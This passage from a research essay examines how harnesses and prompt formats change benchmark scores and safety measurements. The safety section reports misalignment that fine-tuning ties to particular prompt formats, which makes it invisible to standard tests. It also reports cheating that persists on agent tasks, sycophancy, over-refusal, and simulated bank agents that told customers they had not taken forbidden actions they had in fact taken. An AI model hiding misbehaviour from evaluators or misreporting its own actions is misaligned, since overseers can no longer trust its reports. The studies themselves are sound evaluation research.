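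Even Claude's result does not establish a match between model and harness. Claude Code might be a better harness for every model, in which case its advantage is a harness effect and not an interaction. Telling these apart would require running GPT in Claude Code and Claude in Codex, which Li and colleagues did not do. Without those runs, a match between GPT and Codex could also go unnoticed. If other models do badly in Codex, as the untrained Qwen model in *Polar* did, then an average result for GPT there would be better than expected from the separate effects of model and harness.

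Developers also rarely disclose which harnesses they used in training, and a product may have changed since the model was trained. So GPT's results are evidence against the rule that a model does best in its developer's harness, but weaker evidence on whether it matters how closely a harness resembles the one used in training.

Giving each model its native harness doesn't produce a consistent winner either. Claude leads by 5.2 points on TUA-Bench, but GPT leads by 2.0 on ALE-CLI and 6.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.

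### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness also determines what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. The score rewards solving the games in few actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results in two harnesses for the semi-private set of games, which ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, does not publish:

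| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the Standard harness, the model writes visible notes and decides which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. Across the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

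The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning levels as well as different harnesses. When the reasoning level was held fixed, the Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models across providers, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. Its testing policy is to report the two scores separately and label each result.

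When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses because ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's own general intelligence, not the human ingenuity in a purpose-built system. In tests with Duke University, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection doesn't fully apply to the Provider Adapter, because saving reasoning and compacting a conversation give the model no information about a particular game.

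OpenAI had complained about the official setup before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with this harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

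OpenAI attributes the result partly to how well the harness matches its models' training. It trains them to keep their private reasoning in the conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long, so a harness that does neither is unfamiliar to them. This is plausible, but losing earlier reasoning and having to work out the game again would hurt almost any player, whatever its training. Astra's score also rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting really produces no hidden reasoning, there was none to retain, which suggests that retained reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

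Evaluators would need to run another developer's model in both harnesses to find out how much of the gain is specific to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's announcement gives results from both harnesses only for Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in official testing in July, at high reasoning effort only. Astra scored 54.8% at the same nominal effort in the Standard harness, a lead of 24.6 points. The lead is 32.5 points if we use Astra's maximum setting instead.

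Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in Strands's own harness. This is a vendor's figure, and the harness differs from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, so the two scores are not a controlled comparison. If the claim holds up, OpenAI's models are not the only ones that gain a lot from a richer harness. The two models would also be almost tied, but their scores would be too close to 100% for the benchmark to show whether one was better.

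OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagree about whether the shared interface was neutral. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, and the disagreement was essentially about whether ARC Prize had used an older style of API (the interface through which a harness reaches the model) without some newer features. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API, while MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on another agent benchmark between its own API and the widely used older format. Sending every model through the same API may therefore lower some models' scores much more than others'.

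Comparing scores from different harnesses is worse than using either harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra still leads, but by 55 points instead of 92.

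### The better harness depends on the task

A natural response to all this would be to find out which harness suits each model. But a model's preference can reverse from one benchmark to the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four models in four harnesses, with four runs per task. Two of their benchmarks were SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software issues, and LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. The results for two of the models and two of the harnesses were:

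| Average score (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | −5.6 |
| SWE-bench-45, OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | +30.6 |
| LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI | 50.7 | 87.0 | +36.3 |
| LOCA-Bench, OpenCode | 31.0 | 21.0 | −10.0 |

MiniMax leads in OpenCode and trails in Codex on software issues, but the reverse is true on LOCA-Bench. The smaller leads may not be reliable (5.6 points is ten attempts out of 180), but MiniMax's scores differed between harnesses by far more than chance could explain. On software issues, it scored about twice as high in OpenCode as in Codex, while on LOCA-Bench it scored about four times as high in Codex. If Codex's format simply suited MiniMax badly, we would expect it to do badly in Codex on both sets of tasks.

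OpenAI made Codex but neither of these models, so native training cannot explain MiniMax's 87.0%, which is higher than the 76.0% that GPT-5.5 reached in Codex. All four models did best on LOCA-Bench in Codex, probably because something about the harness, such as how it manages long contexts, suits this kind of task.

Li and colleagues also found that the best harness depended on the benchmark for four of their five models. The fifth, Kimi, did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

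Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a run was valid, meaning that it ended normally and produced output the evaluator could score, whether or not the answer was right. This helps separate failures to deliver work from failures to do the task. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark of 30 tasks in which agents select skills and produce files, MiniMax scored 36.4 in Codex and 93.5 in OpenCode. But only a little over a third of its Codex runs were valid, and those averaged about 95. The valid runs may have been on easier tasks, but most of the gap probably comes from the invalid runs.

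A model can finish every run validly in one harness and still score far lower than it does in another. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 finished validly in every Codex run but scored 12.0. In OpenCode, it finished validly in 88% of runs and scored 70.4. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Kimi had planned actions that it never turned into tool calls. They found this in 6.75% of the Codex runs, but those runs scored almost the same as the others, so the missing calls cannot account for the difference, and its cause is still unclear.

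They also calculated interactions, but for the rate of valid completion rather than for task scores. Kimi's valid completion rate in Codex was 17.6 points below what the averages predicted on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench. Averaged over six benchmarks, the interaction was only 0.1 points. A summary across many benchmarks can therefore hide a harness's large positive or negative effects on a model in particular tasks.

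### Models still differ more than harnesses

Some researchers have found much smaller effects. According to Li and colleagues, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that pass rates changed only slightly between harnesses, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. They also cite Huang and Sun's (2026) analysis of ALE-Claw, which found that results varied more across models than across harnesses, and that a lean harness kept its accuracy at lower cost.

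These findings are compatible with the reversals. Li and colleagues' own results on Terminal-Bench 4 also show a much larger spread across models than across harnesses. The five models' average scores over the four shared harnesses range from 6.7% to 54.0%, while the harnesses' averages over the models range only from 27.9% to 34.6%. If we split the variance of the 20 scores, models account for about 88%, harnesses for 2% and interactions between the two for 10%. Each task was run only once, so chance could account for most of the harness share and about half of the interaction share.

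Yet the interactions between model and harness are large enough to reorder the top models. The averages of Claude, GPT and GLM lie within 15 points of each other, while Claude's score varies by 27 points between harnesses. The large overall spread between models comes mostly from Kimi and DeepSeek, which did not come close to the leaders in any shared harness on this benchmark. Knowing that models differ more than harnesses on average is therefore little help in choosing between Claude and GPT.

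Weaker models may be more sensitive to the harness. Li and colleagues report this as a finding of *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which also found that the most common failure was output that didn't follow the required format. Li and colleagues' own data only partly support the claim about weaker models. Kimi's score varied most between the shared harnesses on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 14 and 16 points, while GPT's varied by 5 and 9. But on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude's score varied most. DeepSeek's barely changed there, but it solved so few tasks that its score couldn't fall much.

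The choice of harness can greatly change the scores of models small enough to run on a laptop. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested four open models in four harnesses and report average scores of 0.886 for their own harness and 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for the others. The size of the lead deserves some caution because they were testing their own harness. But the records show that many runs scored low because they stopped early. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 53 of the 54 runs in the other harnesses stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least 90 minutes.

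The Mingbird harness does not treat a task as finished until the files pass a set of checks. When Wang and Huang turned off five of the six mechanisms that do this, the average score on 18 held-out tasks fell by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not close the gap. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between whole harnesses. It shows that a harness can raise scores by doing work that the model fails to do, even if the harness does not resemble the model's training.

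Epoch AI considers a standardised harness usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. It warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark. It also reports that switching harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. These figures alone don't show how much the gap between the two models would change. If the same switch helped both models by those amounts, the gap would change by 4 points, but if it helped one and hurt the other, it would change by 26.

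Li and colleagues' results show that the second case can happen: moving from OpenHands to PI raised GPT's score by 11.1 points and lowered Claude's by 27.0. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by at least 43 points in every shared harness, so a standardised harness is enough to show that GPT is better on that benchmark. The order of GPT and Claude depends on which harness the evaluator makes the standard, so standardising doesn't settle which of them is better.

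## Do measurements of safety-relevant behaviour depend on format too?

Changing the prompt format can change how models rank on measures of sycophancy and perhaps rule-following. It can also hide harmful behaviour that training has tied to a particular kind of prompt. These effects are harder to correct than format effects on measures of skill, because evaluators can't simply look for the format with the best score.

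### Skills and tendencies

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. If a model solves a problem in one format and fails in another, it can solve the problem, unless it guessed or the scoring was wrong. It therefore makes sense to look for the format in which a model scores highest.

Tendencies don't work this way. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its replies under one prompt and in 30% under another. Both rates are accurate for their own prompts, and how much each one matters depends on how often that kind of prompt comes up in use. The highest rate is the right one to use only when an evaluator is asking whether the model can be made to behave badly at all.

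Both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure. A model that refuses every request, for example, avoids helping criminals but also fails people with legitimate requests. The usual statistical models of test scores assume that success becomes more likely as ability rises. For tendencies, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead uses a curve in which success is most likely inside an "ideal band". The paper also found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, so they are not just products of a single test.

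A prompt format that a model handles badly usually lowers its score on a skill test, but on a safety test it can make the model look either safer or more dangerous. An agent might look safe only because it cannot write the valid tool call needed to make a forbidden payment. Another agent might break a rule because the harness presented the rule in a format the agent handles badly.

### Sycophancy in three formats

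Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same sycophancy questions with and without answer options. The share of non-sycophantic replies was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. GPT-5.2 scored highest with options, and Claude Opus 4.6 without them.

Scoring may explain some of the difference between formats. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could have raised the open-ended scores, although MMLU scores were 9.2 points lower in the open-ended format. The comparison also used only 70 sycophancy questions.

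Gringras's main experiment avoids this problem because the models always ended by choosing from the answer options, and the same program scored their choices. One of its harnesses, called map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately, usually without seeing the answer options, and combine the results. Compared with asking the question directly, this harness lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The gap between the two models changed by 35.6 points, while the average over all models with sycophancy data rose by 0.4.

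Across all four safety benchmarks, the interaction between model and harness was far too large to be due to chance. It remained clear when Gringras left out Opus 4.6, which had helped build the test software. However, the experiment didn't control the models' training, so it can't show that a format match caused the interaction.

Rewording a prompt without changing the kind of answer required has less regular effects. In a five-day project in mid-2026, newcomers to the field tested 14 models on honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy, with 26 variations of each prompt. Rewording changed almost every model's sycophancy score by more than repeating the original prompt did, but the evidence was weaker for honesty and persuasion. The effects were not consistently larger for bigger changes of wording or for weaker models. The clearest pattern was that framing a question as hypothetical increased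 sycophancy, mainly in less capable models.

Many scores in that project were already close to 0 or 1 and had little room to move in one direction, so a small shift in them is poor evidence that a model is stable. The team also used only two or three original prompts per evaluation and compared each model with its own baseline, so the results don't establish whether rewording changes which model looks safest.

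### Behaviour that appears only under familiar prompts

Training can tie a tendency to a format, just as it can tie a skill to one. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A behaviour is conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it.

They give the example of researchers who fine-tune a model on harmful answers. Every training example begins with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." (A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message.) The researchers then test the model under a different system prompt, and it seems barely changed. This test doesn't show whether the training failed to make the model misaligned (inclined to act against people's interests) or made it misaligned mainly when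 the training prompt is present.

To tell them apart, the researchers could measure the change in bad behaviour under each prompt p:

Δ(p) = rate after training with p − rate before training with p

If training failed, Δ is close to zero for both prompts. If the behaviour is conditional, Δ is large for the training prompt and close to zero for the other. Subtracting the earlier rate is necessary because the evil-assistant prompt contains an instruction to be malicious, so the model might behave badly under it even before training.

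An irrelevant training prompt is a cleaner test because it does not ask for the behaviour. Riché and Warncke used several, including a sentence about the rotation of Venus. In most of their set-ups, training with an irrelevant prompt weakened at least some of the trained behaviours when the prompt was absent. The exception was a model that learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress its behaviour and sometimes strengthened it. Each result comes from a single training run, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

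Conditionalisation matters in practice because some developers deliberately change the prompt between training and use. *Inoculation Prompting* proposes a method in which the developer adds a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompt, then removes the request before testing. The trait then appears much less often. Riché and Warncke argue that part of the improvement comes simply from changing the prompt. But *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that such prompts reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and that some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time. Conditionalisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

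Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much a standard test can miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on the flawed code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They then repeated the test with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template:

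| Misaligned answers (%) | No system prompt | Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code in training | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% flawed code | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% flawed code | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The template looks like the coding data but contains no harmful request, and GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with it. The behaviour therefore came from the training, and the format brought it out. When 90% of the training code was flawed, the two models differed by about two points at most on the standard questions and by 18.3 points with the template.

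These experiments were small and used deliberately bad data. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to cheat on their training tasks. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks.

### Good advice in the wrong setting

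The training data need not contain anything harmful. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as advice to keep and share research data. They then asked the models similar questions about settings where the same advice would be wrong, such as a mobile app that holds users' data. A judge model rated 0.2–2.4% of the answers as misaligned before training and 11.9–31.2% afterwards. When the training answers recommended choosing farm animals by sex and the test questions were about people, the rate rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

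General safety tests showed almost no difference between the original model and the model after privacy training. The trained model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions but to only 0.8% of the questions in a standard misalignment test.

Bakman and colleagues had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, so they checked whether shared wording caused the effect. Paraphrasing the questions reduced misalignment but left it well above the original rates. They attribute the transfer to similar internal representations of the two kinds of question. Reducing that similarity during fine-tuning lowered misalignment in most settings. But the models also fitted the training answers less closely, so weaker learning may explain some of the improvement.

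On the privacy task, adding 50 good answers from the test domain to the training data brought misalignment back to its original rate. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. Putting good answers from the test domain in the prompt also removed most of the effect. Worked examples in the prompt often help evaluators see a skill the model already has, but here they would change the tendency the test is supposed to measure.

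### Banking rules in five harnesses

For agents, the harness can affect compliance with rules as well as success on tasks. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. Each model handled the same 156 cases in each of five harnesses. A program checked each agent's actions and messages, and counted violations (doing something forbidden) separately from over-refusals (failing to do something required). A case was correct if it contained neither.

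Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed little, from 87.3% to 92.1% correct. The differences for individual models were larger. Three of the harnesses gave these results:

| Cases handled correctly (%) | Full manual in the prompt | Manual available only by search | Full manual and a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 89.7 | 82.1 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.6 | 89.7 | 92.9 |
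| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 88.5 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.3 |

In the harness with a reviewer, a second copy of the model checked each proposed action and message. Qwen ranked first in this harness and last when it had to search for the rules. Its first place is fragile because it beat DeepSeek-V4-flash by only one case. Its drop of 11.5 points, or 18 cases, is more reliable, and it remained significant after Huyut corrected for multiple comparisons.

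The test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07. If every harness affected the four models equally, differences at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the best model depends on the harness.

Some of the differences may come from missing information rather than a poor format match, because some agents may have broken rules they had never seen. Agents committed violations in 17.1% of cases when the search harness failed to return a relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% when it returned one.

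Many other violations came from a lack of skill. The most common failure was cancelling a loan against the rules, often after the 14-day limit. Agents misjudged this limit in every harness, and the reviewer did not help, probably because it miscounted the days too. A model with better arithmetic would break fewer rules on this test even if it were no more inclined to follow them.

The results also depend on whether a test scores the agent's actions or only its messages. In 26% of cases with a violation, two judge models both found that the agent had told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action. The figure was 41% in the harness where the model wrote its actions and its message in a single reply. A test that scored only the messages would have counted these violations as correct refusals.

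### Safer model or worse format match?

Suppose model A behaves badly in 3% of chat conversations and 5% of agent tasks, while model B does so in 1% and 20%. B looks safer in a chat test, but only because the test leaves out agent tasks, where B behaves badly far more often. A shared prompt can therefore represent one model's risky situations well and another's poorly. Averaging over more prompts helps only if some of them bring out the bad behaviour.

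One way to check is to test both models in formats that resemble each one's training and normal use. If B's rate is lower in every format, a bad match is a less likely explanation. The untrained version of each model should get the same prompts, because a prompt might cause bad behaviour in any model. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar control in another experiment. Models trained on flawed code for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions framed as class material, while models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers.

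Evaluators should also count what the model does in place of the bad behaviour. If B commits fewer violations than A but writes more invalid tool calls or leaves more permitted tasks unfinished, it may just be having trouble using the harness. If B completes permitted tasks as often as A and still breaks fewer rules, there is much better evidence of a real difference. Huyut's reviewer passes this check because it cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% while over-refusals stayed about the same.

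The most direct evidence would come from training copies of one model on the same behaviour, each in a different format, and then testing every copy in every format. If each copy behaves worst in its own training format, the match between training and test formats is responsible for the worse behaviour. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a finished commercial model.

Even a large test that finds no bad replies in one format doesn't rule them out in others. If none of n independent replies is bad, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, or about 0.4% for 800 replies, but that limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Dubiński and colleagues point out that an evaluator who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess which cues bring out the behaviour. Developers know which prompts and harnesses they trained with, so they are much better placed to run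 these tests or tell others which formats to try.

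## Can better prompting put models on an equal footing?

Better prompting can give every model a fair chance to show a skill, and on many question-answering benchmarks, simply asking a model to reason before answering produces most of the improvement. But evaluators have no neutral rule for choosing prompts. Even after an automatic search for good prompts, which of two models scores higher can depend on the search program the evaluator used.

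### Three things a comparison might measure

A company that wants a chatbot for the public needs to know how well each model handles the prompts ordinary people write. If a model does badly with a common format, users will notice, so the comparison should count that weakness. Equal footing here means every model gets the same prompts, in roughly the proportions in which people write them.

A team that plans to use a model with one fixed prompt can try many prompts and keep the best, so the model's performance with the others hardly matters to the team. It wants to know the best each model can do, and a fair comparison requires equal effort to find a good prompt for each.

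Other teams will fine-tune whichever model they choose. They want to know how well each model performs after fine-tuning, so a fair comparison gives every model the same preparation.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers presenting a new model use the average score over many prompt wordings, and that teams building a particular application use the maximum. A model can win on one metric and lose on the other even when both are measured correctly.

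### Averaging over many prompts

One shared prompt leaves the interaction between model and format in the result. Averaging over several prompts looks like a natural remedy, but it answers only one of these questions. Here are some invented scores for two models in three formats:

| Invented scores (%) | Plain text | Markdown | JSON | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 74 |
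| Model B | 76 | 80 | 54 | 70 | 80 |

If the shared prompt is in plain text or Markdown, B wins. If it is in JSON, A wins. A has the higher average and B has the higher maximum. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products where users write their own prompts:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

A gets 0.74 × 0.99 = 0.733 and B gets 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720. A scores slightly higher, but a team that controls its own prompt should still choose B.

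The average also depends on which prompts are in the pool. Suppose the evaluator adds two slightly reworded versions of the Markdown prompt, and both models score the same on them as on the original. A's average rises to 73.4 and B's to 74.0, so B now wins, although the evaluator has learned nothing about either model. Leaving out JSON would put B ahead by five points.

Mizrahi and colleagues built a much larger pool of prompts by having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks. After removing faulty paraphrases, they had about 175 to 240 per task, and they tested up to 16 open models on each task. To measure how similar the model rankings were across paraphrases, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter,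 and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

The prompts for the harder tasks all included an example of the required answer format, which may be one reason the rankings agreed better. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models were different too. Mizrahi and colleagues also report that on 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 175 paraphrases make more than 15,000 pairs.

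Even a large pool like this isn't neutral. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the paraphrases, and its wording might be closer to some models' training text than to others'. Mizrahi and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2023), who found that models did better with instructions they had seen in training than with newly written ones. But rankings were also unstable across paraphrases that people wrote after the models were trained, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's style doesn't explain all of the instability. Every prompt in the pool also calls for a written answer. Adding cloze prompts would change the average, and to justify their share of the pool, an evaluator would have to say whose use of the models the test is supposed to represent.

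When one model is far ahead, the choice of prompt may not matter. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points, and no group of templates suited all the models.

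### Choosing the best prompt for each model

A model's score with its best instruction can be far higher than its average over many instructions. On a task about rhyming words in Mizrahi and colleagues' test, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place, each scoring 0.74 with its best instruction. Their averages over all the instructions were 0.17 and 0.15. Chance cannot produce gaps that large. A developer could get good results from either model after searching for a good instruction, but a user who typed the first wording that came to mind probably would not.

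Smaller differences between prompts are harder to trust, because searching for the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 75% with each of ten prompts, and the evaluator tests them on a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The standard error of each score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 3.1 points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of the ten prompts will therefore look about 1.54 × 3.1 ≈ 4.7 points better than it is, even though all ten are equally good. With 100 prompts, the factor is 2.51 and the error grows to 7.7 points.

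If the evaluator tries ten prompts on each of two similar models, both scores are too high by about the same amount, and most of the error cancels when we subtract them. But with 100 prompts on one model and ten on the other, the first gains about three points from luck alone. This can easily happen when developers test their own new model thoroughly and its competitors briefly.

In practice, the error is smaller than 4.7 points because evaluators use the same questions for every prompt. A set with unusually easy questions raises all ten scores together, so picking the highest one can't exploit that part of the luck. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, then

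selection error ≈ 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

In Hua and colleagues' human check of Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond, verdicts under different templates agreed at 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using this as a rough value for ρ reduces the error from 4.7 to about 2.7 points. The error falls further for a model that gets the same questions right whatever the prompt, so picking the best prompt inflates an erratic model's score more than a steady one's.

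The evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, held-out set. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the reported score is right on average. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this to anyone who uses the maximum. However, splitting 198 questions in half raises the standard error of the reported score to 4.4 points and makes the search more likely to pick the wrong prompt. The evaluator must not return to the search after seeing the held-out score, because choosing between several held-out scores brings the bias back.

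### What counts as equal effort?

Giving each model its best prompt is fair only if the search is equally thorough for each model. An elicitation protocol sets the rules of the search in advance. Mizrahi and colleagues used a simple one for four OpenAI models on ten tasks. They tried all the instructions for a task on ten questions, tried the best 100 on another ten, and ran the best ten on the remaining questions. For all 40 pairs of model and task, this search found an instruction that scored higher than the benchmark's own, and 26 of the differences were statistically significant. The protocol treats the models equally, but its first round is crude, because a good instruction can easily score badly on ten questions. It also uses the same questions to choose the best instruction and to report its score, so some selection error remains.

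Automatic prompt optimisation goes further by writing new prompts, without changing the model's weights. The optimiser starts with a basic prompt and runs the model on some training questions. A second model then proposes better instructions, sometimes using the failed attempts, and the optimiser keeps the versions that score best. Many optimisers also add worked examples from questions that the tested model answered correctly. This gives every model examples in its own style, which is what restored Mathstral's score on grade-school mathematics.

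Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, compared five models from 2024, whose names they keep confidential, before and after optimising the instructions for each one. They used three public benchmarks and five tasks from the software company SAP. To measure how much the rankings changed, they calculated Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, its formula for five models is

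τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / 10

The average over the eight tasks was 0.23, meaning that roughly four of the ten pairs of models swapped places. The values ranged from −0.40, when the model acted as a product consultant, to 0.95, when it sorted user requests into three categories.

Some of these reversals are probably just near-ties. Optimisation brought little benefit on OpenbookQA, where the models already did very well, yet τ was −0.11. The GSM8K result is harder to dismiss, but it is odd that an open model with 8 billion parameters came first after optimisation, ahead of three closed models and an open one with 123 billion. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, and some models' scores fell. With a different random start, the optimiser might have found better prompts for the models that lost. GPT-4o gave the feedback for all five models, and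 its suggestions may have suited some better than others.

The choice of optimiser can also change the order. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models with several kinds of prompt on seven benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework developed at Stanford. They used two optimisers that write instructions: MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, and GEPA, which revises instructions in light of the model's mistakes. The results for two of the models on MMLU-Pro were:

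| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 66.1 | 62.2 | +3.9 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | 67.6 | +7.7 |
| Prompt from MIPROv2 | 75.3 | 68.7 | +6.6 |
| Prompt from GEPA | 69.5 | 73.2 | −3.7 |

Both models get an optimised prompt in each of the last two rows, but Gemini scores higher with one optimiser and GPT-4o with the other. The gap moves by 10.3 points, too much to attribute to chance on a test of 1,000 questions. A second run of either optimiser might have found different prompts, though, so the table doesn't prove that GEPA generally suits GPT-4o. If we take each model's higher optimised score, Gemini leads by 2.1 points, but a third optimiser could change that.

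An optimiser can also lower a model's score. Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% on MMLU-Pro with HELM's standard prompt, 68.5% when asked to reason step by step, and 56.5% with the prompt from MIPROv2. Aali and colleagues kept the leaderboard's test questions out of the search, but they had only 35 questions for choosing between candidate prompts on this benchmark. At 65% accuracy, the standard error on 35 questions is about 8 points, so MIPROv2 may have picked a poor prompt that did well on those questions by chance.

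Even a common setting need not mean equal effort. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested optimisers on models that had to find the right moves in chess puzzles. Before any optimisation, three models with their reasoning effort set to "low" gave these results:

| Model | Output tokens per move | Puzzles solved (%) |
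|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9 |

Muse Spark used nearly 600 times as many tokens as Gemini. An evaluator could limit tokens, money or time, but each limit would favour different models. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna cost slightly more per move than Muse Spark but took about a quarter of the time.

Lesort and colleagues tried six prompt optimisers on eight models and found gains in some combinations, no change in others and losses in the rest. They ran each optimiser with its recommended settings rather than giving each the same amount of computation. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the new instructions in every search that needed a second model. It may write prompts that suit Google's other models especially well, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

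### Using the developer's own prompt

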